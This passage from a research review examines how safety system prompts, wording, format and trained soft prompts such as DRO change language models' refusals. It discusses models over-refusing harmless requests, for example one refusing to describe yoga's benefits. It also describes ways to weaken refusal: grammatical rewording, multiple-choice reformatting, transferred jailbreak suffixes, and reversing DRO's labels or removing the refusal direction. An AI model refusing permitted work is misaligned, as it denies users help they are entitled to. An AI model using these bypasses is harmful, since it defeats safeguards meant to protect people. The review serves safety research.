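| "You are a helpful assistant" | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| PSYCHOSAFE | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |

Compared with the one-sentence prompt, the long prompt did little except lower the model's criterion for refusing. False refusals nearly doubled, even though the long prompt included instructions to use context to distinguish intentions and to treat educational questions as harmless. The one-sentence prompt scored slightly better than no prompt, but the difference was eight more refusals among 200 harmful requests and two fewer among 250 harmless ones, which could easily be chance.

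The long prompt improved the quality of refusals much more. On 500 requests from the five risk areas, the share of answers that referred the user to outside support rose from 64.8% with the one-sentence prompt to 95.2% with the long one. A deployer may value this even if the model is no better at deciding which requests to refuse.

Barmina and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on supportive refusals. Without a system prompt, this reduced false refusals from 13.2% to 3.6%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 59.0% to 17.0%. Discriminability dropped from 1.34 to 0.84, which suggests that the model's judgment got worse.

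Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models from four families after safety training on different kinds of answer. Putting "Let's think step by step" before each request made small and mixed differences. Training had a much larger effect. Models trained on explanations without a refusal statement answered substantially more harmless requests that looked harmful than models whose training answers included one. They still answered few harmful requests overall.

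*Self-Guard* reports higher F1 scores for Qwen3, but a lower threshold for refusal could also explain them. There is therefore still little clear evidence that a prompt makes a recent model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Agreement with the hidden-state evidence

The behaviour of most models fits what Zheng and colleagues saw in hidden states. If a safety prompt moves harmful and harmless requests about equally far toward refusal, the criterion should fall and discriminability stay about the same. Llama 2 and Qwen3.5-27B show this pattern on XSTest, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found mostly the same when they compared prompts.

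Adding the refusal direction to hidden states has a similar but more extreme effect. In an example from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a model with the direction added refused to list the benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Hidden states, however, can show whether a model represents harm, while $d'$ measures only how well its refusals track harm. Zhao and colleagues found that models can have more information about harm than their refusals reflect. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses a model's own representation of harmfulness. Across different jailbreaks, it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. A prompt that made refusals depend more closely on this representation would raise $d'$ without improving the model's recognition of harm,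 which is one way to reconcile Mistral's result with its hidden states.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. This may help explain why safety prompts so often increase false refusals. A prompt that mainly pushes hidden states along a shared refusal direction would affect requests of every kind.

The evidence that behaviour and hidden states agree is still indirect. Zheng and colleagues used clear-cut questions and models from 2023, whereas the harmless requests in XSTest are written to resemble harmful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested mostly newer models and didn't examine their hidden states. Measuring behaviour and hidden states in the same models, with the same prompts and requests, would show whether the prompts that raise $d'$ also widen the gap between harmful and harmless hidden states.

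## Why small changes of wording matter

Safety prompts with the same purpose can differ greatly in how well they protect a model. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of eight chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 answered 65 of 100 harmful questions without a safety prompt. It answered 20 with Meta's default prompt for Llama 2, 31 with Mistral's prompt, and 55 with the shortened Llama 2 prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered at least once in 20 attempts.

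| Model | No prompt | Llama 2 default | Mistral | Short Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Orca-2 | 54 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

OpenChat-3.5 also responded quite differently to the three prompts. In the other six models, the three prompts produced results within five percentage points of each other.

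The short prompt leaves out part of the default prompt, and Mistral's is a separate text, so the differences in results could come from length or content as well as wording. The counting rule can also make small differences look large. If every answer independently had a 1.1% chance of being harmful, a model would give at least one harmful answer to about 20% of the questions in 20 attempts at each. With a 4% chance, it would do so for about 56%.

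The causes of such differences are easier to find if we separate three changes: rewording the safety instruction without changing its meaning, changing its format or position, and rewording the user's request.

### Rewording the safety instruction

There is little controlled evidence on paraphrases of safety prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled their three variants of each type of system prompt, so their results don't show how much the variants differed in effect. The variants also aren't strict paraphrases. One vague Refuse prompt tells the model to avoid helping with unsafe requests, while another tells it to put preventing harm above completing the task.

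In their comparison of vague and more explicit prompts, 12 of the 13 models refused more readily with the explicit ones. For a model with a discriminability of 2.4, the average change in criterion from vague prompts to prompts with a fallback would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 76% to 80%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 6%. These changes are far smaller than the differences in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, but an average over many models and prompts can hide a single model that responds strongly to one phrase.

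Researchers have studied rewording more closely in question answering. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same questions into 12 templates with equivalent meanings and gave them to 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two versions of a prompt, and $y$ the correct next token. If the hidden states are close together, then approximately

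$$\big|\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\big|\;\le\;\lVert\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state. The right-hand side is only an upper limit because the direction of the change also matters. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and two rewordings each move the hidden state by a distance of 5, so the limit is 2.5 for both. A move of (3, 4) reaches the limit and makes the token about 12 times as likely, while a move of (4, −3) is perpendicular to the gradient and leaves the token's probability unchanged.

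In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, which makes different answers possible.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The classifier's vectors were all scaled to length one before their distances were measured, but a distance of 70 is only possible without such scaling. Hidden states in language models usually grow longer from layer to layer, so some of the increase may come from their length.

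Liu and Chu also removed the difference between the two hidden states at a chosen layer, and the model became less sensitive to the choice of template. This confirms that the difference contributes to the changed output. But it doesn't explain why the model separates the prompts, and making two hidden states equal will almost inevitably make the later calculations more alike anyway.

Liu and Chu then compared kinds of rewording and found that typing errors moved the hidden states most, followed by formatting errors such as stray punctuation and extra spaces, and then synonyms. Their explanation is that a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase preserves most of the tokens. A misspelling in a safety prompt could therefore matter more than a careful paraphrase, but they didn't test any safety tasks.

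### Changing the format or position

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts that contained solved examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats, though this is a maximum and not a typical difference. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity.

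Some of this variation can also come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tests this by replacing rigid scoring rules with a language model that judges whether an answer means the same as the correct one. Refusal rates measured by string matching can be wrong for a similar reason, because a new safety prompt can lead a model to phrase refusals in unusual ways that the matching misses.

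Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse fewer harmful requests when the marker tokens after the user's message are missing. This is the closest evidence on how format affects refusals, but removing the markers is a more drastic change than adding a line break, because chat training always includes them.

None of these studies moved the same safety prompt from before the request to after it while keeping everything else fixed. There is reason to expect this to have an effect, because a prompt after the request can draw information from the request, unlike one at the start of the input, and is closer to the start of the answer. But these reasons don't establish how large the effect would be, or whether it would also raise false refusals.

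### Rewording the user's request

The evidence on the user's wording is much stronger and comes from actual refusals. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, including questions and passive sentences. They gave every version to 16 models and counted a request as answered if any of ten attempts produced a harmful answer.

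Compared with commands, the worst form raised attack success by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). The same form was worst for all 16 models, so little of the increase can come from the exaggeration that normally results from choosing the worst of seven forms. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since in three of the eight model families the larger model was more sensitive to grammar than the smaller one.

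Rewording also changes how models respond to harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected 2,000 harmless requests that sound risky and produced five paraphrases of each. They placed every version inside the same safety instruction, and models accepted some phrasings but refused others that were close in meaning. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because they set the sampling temperature to zero.

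The test probably produces more contradictory decisions than ordinary requests would, for two reasons. Anonto and colleagues kept only paraphrases that automatic classifiers gave a middling safety score, which are the requests most likely to be close calls for a model. Some paraphrases also contained a keyword that had been deliberately softened or hardened, which can make a request sound less or more suspicious to a human reader too.

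The effect of wording also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varied how firmly an instruction required an answer. On a task about offensive language, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time with the least demanding wording. Several models refused less when the wording forced them to answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, wording made little or no difference. Forcing an answer also changes the instruction's meaning, so these results don't isolate the effect of paraphrasing, but they suggest that wording matters most when the subject already makes refusal plausible.

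The format of a request can also matter. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that turning harmful requests into forced multiple-choice questions weakened refusal in many of the 14 models they tested. Adding a safety preamble restored much of the refusal in several of the stronger models.

### Unequal shifts and the decision boundary

Safety prompts may differ in effect because they move requests toward refusal by different amounts. If a request has a refusal score $z$ without a safety prompt and a particular wording adds $s$, the probability of refusal is $p=\sigma(z+s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that Zheng and colleagues used.

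In the following illustration, with invented numbers, a weak wording adds 0.5 and a strong one adds 2.

| Score without prompt | Refusal without prompt | With weak wording | With strong wording | Difference between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 11.9% | 9 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 73.1% | 35 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 99.3% | 2 points |

A small change in the score changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount, and this factor is greatest at $p=0.5$. Wording therefore matters most for requests that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer.

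Zheng and colleagues provide partial evidence that safety prompts shift a model's hidden states by different amounts. Their three prompts all moved the hidden states in similar directions, so the prompts could plausibly differ mainly in how far they move a request. But the paper shows the distances only in plots, and the experiments didn't establish that a larger shift causes the stronger protection. To test this, researchers could lengthen the short prompt's shift to match the default prompt's, then check whether compliance with harmful requests falls to the same level.

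Evidence for the role of the boundary is also indirect. *ProSA* (2024) tested three open models with 12 templates on commonsense questions and found that the models were most confident on questions where the template made little difference. This would be expected if wording mostly changes close decisions, but the experiment was correlational and did not involve refusals. If the boundary matters, a larger model should be more stable only on questions that it answers more confidently. This fits a summary of the same work in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), which says that larger models aren't uniformly more robust.

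The boundary can't fully explain Zheng and colleagues' results, because the same safety prompt evidently had very different strengths in models that started at similar levels. Without a safety prompt, Orca-2 answered 54% of the harmful questions, OpenChat-3.5-1210 answered 58%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 answered 65%. If we convert the overall rates to the scale of $z$, the short prompt moved Orca-2 by 3.6 toward refusal and OpenChat-3.5-1210 by 3.1, but Mistral by only 0.4. The default prompt moved Mistral by 2.0.

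On this scale, some models may also be more sensitive to wording than they appear. OpenChat-3.5-1210 answered 3% of the harmful questions with the default prompt and 6% with the short one, a difference of 0.7 in $z$. In Mistral, the difference was 1.6. The gap was 3 percentage points in OpenChat and 35 in Mistral partly because OpenChat's rate was already so close to zero. With only 100 questions, though, the difference between 3% and 6% could easily be chance.

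### Surface cues from training

A model may also respond to surface features of a text that happened to accompany refusals in its training data. There is direct evidence of this for the user's request. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless commands using the model's hidden states, then tested it on the other grammatical forms. Its accuracy stayed at around 70% in every form, while attack success varied widely. That accuracy isn't especially good, since guessing would give 50%, but the result suggests that changing a request's grammar weakens refusal without making harm harder to recognize.

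Klerings and colleagues then manipulated how Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, represents grammar. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many features, most of which correspond to recognizable properties of the text. One feature was more active in commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered that was not phrased as a command. Strengthening random features by the same amount still caused refusals in 18% of these cases. The researchers suggest that many of the requests were so close to the boundary between answering and refusing that almost any disturbance could cause a refusal.

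Refusal in this model seems to depend on both the harmfulness of a request and its grammatical form. Strengthening the grammatical feature made the model refuse harmless requests, but only in about half to two thirds of cases. Weakening it in harmful commands stopped 23% of the refusals, but the model gave a harmful answer in only 8% of cases. In many of the others, it wrote something harmless on the subject.

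Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to safety training. They found far more commands than other grammatical forms in three open training datasets. Training on more varied grammar lowered the worst attack success rate from 85% to 8% without reducing the model's general abilities. This is good evidence that the training data caused much of the sensitivity.

Small cues can have just as strong an effect when they appear in the model's own answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of the answers that the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model that had not yet gone through chat training, gave to the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest. The share of harmful answers was 42.4% when they began with "Okay" and a comma, and 0.2% when they began with a full stop and two line breaks before "Okay".

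With the second opening, the model tended to reason about the request before responding. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in part of Olmo's training data, which may explain why the word can prompt reasoning. That doesn't explain why the two openings had different effects, because both moved the hidden states toward those of reasoning texts. The experiment changed the start of the answer, not a safety prompt, so the figures don't show how much punctuation matters in a system prompt.

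Wang and colleagues tested the influence of training data directly, but only for mathematical reasoning. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout one stage of the training data and retrained the model. When instructed to "Think duck duck goose", the retrained model answered 17% of questions on a mathematics test correctly, compared with 6% for the model trained on the original data. With "Think step by step", the retrained model scored 15%. An instruction can therefore get its effect from the training texts in which it appeared, even if its literal meaning has nothing to do with the task.

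Safety prompts may work partly in the same way. A phrase that often came before refusals in one model's training data could cue refusal more strongly in that model than in another. This would help explain why the short prompt worked so well in Orca-2 and so poorly in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. It would also fit Sclar and colleagues' finding that how well a format works in one model is only weakly related to how well it works in another. But nobody has traced the differences in the effects of Zheng and colleagues' prompts to training data.

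Researchers could directly test whether a safety prompt's exact words matter by adapting a method from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which rewrites a text in three versions. The first changes only the words and keeps all entities, events and actions, the second may drop one of these elements, and the third may drop any number. If refusals of harmful requests changed substantially between the safety prompt and its first version, the exact words would matter. If they changed only in the later versions, content would be the better explanation.

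### Attention in long conversations

A safety prompt may also lose influence as a conversation grows, because its tokens share a fixed amount of attention with everything that follows. This could make wording matter more in real use, since if two prompts work equally well at the start, the one whose tokens receive more attention might keep its effect longer. It can't explain the differences in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where every input contained one short question.

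None of the experiments described here tested this. Gupta and Tanwisuth used separate requests and note that conversation history could change their results. Wang and colleagues report a loosely related finding about reasoning. When they inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer, Olmo-3-7B solved 69% to 71% of the mathematics problems, compared with 38% without it. When they inserted it in the third to sixth paragraphs, the model solved only 23% to 30%. The later cues were no further from the text they were meant to affect, so distance alone can't explain why they failed, and apparently what the model has already written can outweigh a cue.

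To test whether a safety prompt weakens because attention to it fades, researchers could put harmless conversations of increasing length between the prompt and the same harmful request. They would need to measure refusals and the attention from the request's tokens to the prompt, then restore that attention artificially. If refusals recovered, fading attention would be a cause of the decline in refusals. If they didn't, the content of the conversation would be the more likely cause.

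## Training a soft prompt along the refusal direction

Written safety prompts often cause false refusals because they tend to move both harmful and harmless requests toward refusal. Zheng and colleagues used their hidden-state analysis to design Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which trains a soft prompt to move harmful requests further toward refusal and harmless ones away from it.

### Fitting the refusal direction

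DRO first estimates a refusal direction for the model. Zheng and colleagues reused the 800 hidden states from their earlier analysis and the same two steps, principal component analysis and logistic regression, but kept four components instead of two. This reduces each hidden state $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, to four coordinates:

$$g(x)=V^{\top}(x-a)$$

Here $a$ is the mean of the hidden states, and the four columns of $V$ are the principal components. The regression on refusal rates then gives each hidden state a refusal score,

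$$f_r(x)=w_r\cdot g(x)+b_r$$

where $w_r$ is the refusal direction in the four-dimensional space and $b_r$ is a constant. The third and fourth components of $w_r$ were usually close to zero, so the researchers saw no reason to use more than four dimensions. They fitted a second regression to the labels "harmful" and "harmless", which gives a harmfulness score $f_h(x)=w_h\cdot g(x)+b_h$.

The 200 matched questions from the earlier analysis also serve as the training set.

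### Training the embeddings

Training starts from a written safety prompt of $L$ tokens, whose embeddings form a table $\theta_0$ of $n\times L$ numbers. DRO copies this table into $\theta$ and then adjusts only $\theta$. The model and both regressions stay fixed. For a given question, let $x_0$ be the hidden state with the written prompt and $x_\theta$ the hidden state with the trained one. The refusal score changes by

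$$\Delta_r=f_r(x_\theta)-f_r(x_0)=w_r\cdot\big(g(x_\theta)-g(x_0)\big)$$

and the refusal loss is

$$\mathcal L_r=-\,l\,\log\sigma(\Delta_r)-(1-l)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $l$ is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one. At the start, $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$, so $\Delta_r=0$ and every question costs $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69.

| Change in refusal score | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless |
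|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

If a prompt raises the scores of one harmful and one harmless question by 2 each, the average loss goes up from 0.69 to 1.13. The training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions, so making the model more willing to refuse everything, which signal detection theory calls lowering the criterion, doesn't reduce the loss. The optimizer has to find a prompt that affects the two kinds of question differently.

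The harmfulness loss $\mathcal L_h$ has the same form, with $f_h$ in place of $f_r$. It is meant to keep harmful and harmless questions distinguishable during training.

Both losses depend on only four coordinates of the hidden state. Without a further term, training could change the remaining $n-4$ dimensions at no cost and destroy information that the model needs to write a good answer. Let $U$ be a matrix whose $n-4$ columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the columns of $V$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

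$$\lVert x_\theta-x_0\rVert^2=\lVert g(x_\theta)-g(x_0)\rVert^2+\lVert U^{\top}(x_\theta-x_0)\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the movement that DRO is meant to produce, and the second is the movement in all other dimensions. Only the second counts toward the regularizer:

$$\mathcal L_U=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}(x_\theta-x_0)\rVert^2}{n},\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_r+\mathcal L_h+\beta\,\mathcal L_U$$

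Suppose a hidden state has three dimensions, $g$ keeps the first two, and the new prompt changes the state by (3, 4, 12). Only the change in the third dimension counts toward $\mathcal L_U$, so $\mathcal L_U=12^2/3=48$. Zheng and colleagues set $\beta=0.001$, which reduces this term to 0.048. They trained each prompt for 160 steps on batches of 50 questions.

Someone could swap the labels and train a prompt that weakens refusal. Zheng and colleagues expect this to damage the model's general abilities, because it would conflict with the model's recognition of harm, but they didn't test it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports disabling refusal with little effect on other capabilities, which gives reason to doubt their prediction.

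### Results on eight models

Zheng and colleagues tested DRO on the same eight 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023. They measured harmful compliance on the first 100 AdvBench requests and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions covering ten kinds of intent, such as theft and defamation. They measured general quality on AlpacaEval by how often a model's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge.

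The paper also compares DRO with ordinary prompt tuning, which starts from the same embeddings but trains them on complete answers generated by the model. A good answer is a refusal of a harmful question or a helpful reply to a harmless one. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the loss for that token is $-\log p$ in a good answer and $-\log(1-p)$ in a bad one.

The table shows averages over the eight models in percent. The written prompt is the Llama 2 default, from which both methods started.

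| | No prompt | Written prompt | Prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct requests answered | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| AdvBench requests answered | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| AdvBench requests answered with a transferred jailbreak | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 65.9 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 |

On 100 new harmless questions, DRO also reduced false refusals from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0%.

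The two improvements came mostly from different models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 answered 62 of the AdvBench requests with the written prompt and 6 after DRO, which accounts for about four fifths of the total reduction on that test. It already had few false refusals. Llama-2-chat and CodeLlama-Instruct already refused every AdvBench request, but false refusals fell from 19% to 5% for Llama-2-chat and from 22% to 7% for CodeLlama-Instruct. Orca-2 improved most clearly in both respects. The number of MaliciousInstruct questions it answered fell from 22 to 1, and its false refusals fell from 5 to none.

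If the average rates belonged to a single model, discriminability would rise from about 2.8 to 4.2 on MaliciousInstruct and the harmless questions, while the criterion would stay near zero. Written prompts, by contrast, mostly shift the criterion. However, the test was easier for harmless requests than for harmful ones. The harmful requests differed from the training questions in content and format, whereas the harmless ones were "How to" questions that the researchers had collected in the same way as the training set. Like many XSTest questions, these harmless questions used verbs that also fit harmful requests, but the researchers had filtered out ambiguous questions.

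The small gain on AlpacaEval means little, because one percentage point is only 8 of the 800 comparisons. With the other two written prompts, the average win rate fell from 63.0% to 61.8% for Mistral's prompt and from 62.6% to 59.6% for the short one. DRO still lowered compliance a great deal with both, for example from 19.1% to 2.5% on AdvBench with the short prompt. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the short prompt has too few vectors to improve safety without losing some quality.

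Prompt tuning did not have this problem with false refusals. Llama-2-chat refused 5% of the harmless questions after either method, while CodeLlama-Instruct refused none after prompt tuning and 7% after DRO. DRO did better on harmful requests unlike the training questions and on general quality.

For the jailbreak test, the researchers took suffixes that an algorithm had optimized against Llama-2-chat and added them to the requests for all eight models. The attack was weak even without a safety prompt. It raised average compliance by less than five points, and Llama-2-chat itself answered only 2% of the requests. Nobody optimized a suffix against the DRO prompts, so the 3.1% is at best a lower bound on what an adaptive attack could achieve.

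### Removing parts of the loss and changing the data

Zheng and colleagues retrained the prompts, removing one part of the loss each time. Although the regularizer has a small weight, removing it dropped the AlpacaEval win rate to 52.6%. Compliance stayed low, at 1.5% on MaliciousInstruct and 1.0% on AdvBench. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the win rate without the regularizer was 34%, compared with 60% for the full method.

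Without the refusal loss, most of the safety gain disappeared. Compliance was 7.8% on MaliciousInstruct and 10.0% on AdvBench, close to the written prompt's results. Leaving out the harmfulness loss made no clear difference with the default prompt, but with the short prompt it raised AdvBench compliance from 2.5% to 6.1%, mostly because of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

Two further tests changed the data that defines the refusal direction. In one, the researchers kept the harmless "How to" questions but replaced the harmful ones with AdvBench requests, which are commands. A request's format now showed whether it was harmful as reliably as its content did. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct was still 1.6%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 59.0%. A likely reason is that the fitted directions partly reflected format, so training also changed how the models handled harmless commands, which are common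 in AlpacaEval.

In the other test, they fitted the direction using only the default prompt and then trained the short one. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct fell from 18.3% to 4.1%, compared with 2.3% when they used all three written prompts. The direction from one prompt therefore helped train another, as expected if different safety prompts move hidden states in similar directions.

### Almost the same words

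To find out whether the trained prompts had acquired a readable meaning, Zheng and colleagues replaced each trained vector with the closest token embedding in the model's vocabulary. In 18 of 24 cases (eight models with three prompts each), this returned the original written prompt exactly. In the other six, a few tokens differed. In one prompt for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, "should not include" became "should have include", yet the model complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before training, so the nearest tokens are a poor guide to what a soft prompt does.

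A model's behaviour can thus depend on differences in its input that are too small to correspond to a change of word. One explanation is that many tiny changes add up. To a first approximation, the refusal score changes by

$$\Delta_r\approx\sum_{k=1}^{L}\nabla_k f_r\cdot\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the movement of the $k$-th embedding and $\nabla_k f_r$ is the gradient of the refusal score with respect to it. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, each gradient has length 0.04, and each embedding moves by 0.5, which is typical of the distances that Zheng and colleagues measured. If every movement follows its gradient, each contributes 0.02 and the score rises by 2. In random directions, movements of the same size would mostly cancel out. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the score would typically change by only about 0.003.

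The result therefore shows what an optimizer can do when it controls hundreds of thousands of numbers at once, not that any slight disturbance would change a model's refusals. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation by trying random movements of the same size.

Newer models show the same sensitivity. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjusted the embeddings of users' requests in five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. This removed nearly all the harmful answers, yet each adjusted embedding was still closest to its original token. Some of this closeness is due to the method, which limits how far an embedding can turn from its starting direction. DRO has no such limit, though its short training may also have kept the embeddings close to where they began.

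Rounding a DRO prompt to text usually restores the written prompt and loses everything the training gained, so deployers who want a better hard prompt have to search over actual tokens.

### DRO as evidence about the refusal direction

DRO's success fits the theory that safety prompts work by moving hidden states toward refusal. When Zheng and colleagues plotted the hidden states after training, harmful requests from the new test sets had moved further along the refusal direction, and harmless ones had moved the opposite way.

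Removing the refusal loss provides better evidence because it is close to a controlled comparison. The prompt had the same starting point and training questions, but training pushed hidden states only along the harmfulness direction. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 then answered 63% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 62% with the written prompt and 6% with full DRO. Making harmful requests more distinct did not make this model refuse more often, which is what one would expect if it already recognized harm.

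In Llama-2-chat, however, the same comparison is hard to interpret because the refusal and harmfulness directions are hard to tell apart. Training without the refusal loss still reduced the model's false refusals from 19% to 7%, nearly as much as the full method did.

A larger problem is that DRO measures refusal in the top layer's last hidden state, from which the model directly predicts the first token of its answer. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the rows of the output matrix for a refusing and a complying first token, moving this state by $\delta$ changes the difference between their scores by $(W_i-W_j)\cdot\delta$. A direction that predicts refusal here may therefore mostly reflect which words the answer will open with. DRO could then be indirectly training the first word of the answer, and its success would be little evidence of how written safety prompts affect earlier layers. Training a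 prompt directly on the first token, with the same regularizer, would show whether the refusal direction adds anything. Ordinary prompt tuning isn't a fair substitute for this test because it trained on whole answers without a regularizer.

The fitted direction may not be the best one either. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found that directions from gradient-based search induced refusal more effectively, and with fewer side effects, than directions computed as a difference between averages. DRO uses logistic regression instead, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that the choice of method matters. A prompt trained along a poorly chosen direction could fail even if the theory were right.

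*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, shifting the vector of an existing token has exactly the same effect on the attention output as adding a prompt token. The match holds for a whole family of hidden states, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. This makes a close connection between prompts and directions plausible. But DRO requires the reverse, a prompt that produces a chosen movement of the hidden state many layers later, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a prompt exists.

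### Later methods that use internal representations

Researchers still use DRO as a baseline, as in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026), and some have developed its idea further. *The Safety Reminder* also reads the top layer, at the position of the last soft-prompt vector. It trains the classifier and the prompt together, whereas DRO fits its classifiers first and then keeps them fixed. After training, the classifier also detects potentially harmful requests to determine when to insert the soft prompt.

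Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, do without a classifier. They start from their earlier proof that a prompt's effect is equivalent to a change in the model's weights. Let $A_0$ be the vector that enters a feed-forward network at the last token of the input without the safety prompt, and $A_s$ the same vector with it. They measure the prompt's strength by

$$\lambda=\frac{A_s\cdot A_0}{\lVert A_0\rVert^2}=\frac{\lVert A_s\rVert}{\lVert A_0\rVert}\cos\theta$$

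where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Training raises $\lambda$ for harmful requests and keeps it near 1 for harmless ones, by minimizing

$$\mathcal L=-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\big(\lambda^2\big)+\rho\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\big((1-\lambda^2)^2\big)$$

averaged over a range of layers. A larger $\rho$ puts more weight on leaving harmless requests alone.

This measure captures only the part of the change that lies along $A_0$. If $A_0=(2,0)$ and $A_s=(2,1)$, then $\lambda=1$ although the prompt has changed the vector. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that $\cos\theta$ stays above 0.9 in practice. But with $\lambda=1$ and $\cos\theta=0.9$, the difference between the two vectors is still 48% as long as $A_0$. The measure also contains no information about refusal, so the case for using it depends on the experiments.

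The experiments used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025, and a one-sentence safety prompt. The researchers had a language model expand JailbreakBench to 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and split them equally among training, selection and testing. They trained soft prompts with 16 values of $\rho$, and did the same with a version of DRO. For their method, the table shows the best soft prompt they highlight. For DRO, it shows the soft prompt with the lowest false refusal rate among those that significantly improved both rates. The values of $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the two rates.

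| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 26.5% | 11.6% | 1.82 | 0.28 |
| Written safety prompt | 13.8% | 19.6% | 1.95 | −0.12 |
| Soft prompt trained on $\lambda$ | 10.0% | 15.6% | 2.30 | −0.14 |
| Soft prompt trained with DRO | 8.9% | 10.7% | 2.59 | −0.05 |

The written prompt mainly made the model more willing to refuse, while both trained prompts also made its refusals better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. This result supports DRO more strongly than the original false-refusal test does, because the harmless requests here share topics with the harmful ones. The figures are somewhat optimistic because both trained prompts were among the best of many candidates on this same test set.

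Dherin and colleagues argue that their method gives more reliable improvements. Of their 11 soft prompts that improved both rates on the selection set, 10 also did so on the test set, compared with 88 of 137 for DRO. But five of the 11 are successive versions from a single training run, so they aren't independent successes. A deployer also needs only one good prompt, and DRO's best prompt was better than theirs. The researchers also describe DRO as less stable because it led the model to refuse 61.5% of harmless requests at $\rho=0$, but their own method led it to refuse more than 50% at low values of $\rho$. Their claim is better supported at high values, where DRO prompts let through more harmful requests than the written prompt did, while their own prompts stayed close to it.

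The comparison tested a modified version of Zheng and colleagues' DRO. It left out the harmfulness loss and multiplied the loss term for harmless requests by $\rho$. The original method corresponds to $\rho=1$, but the next value tested after 0 was 5.

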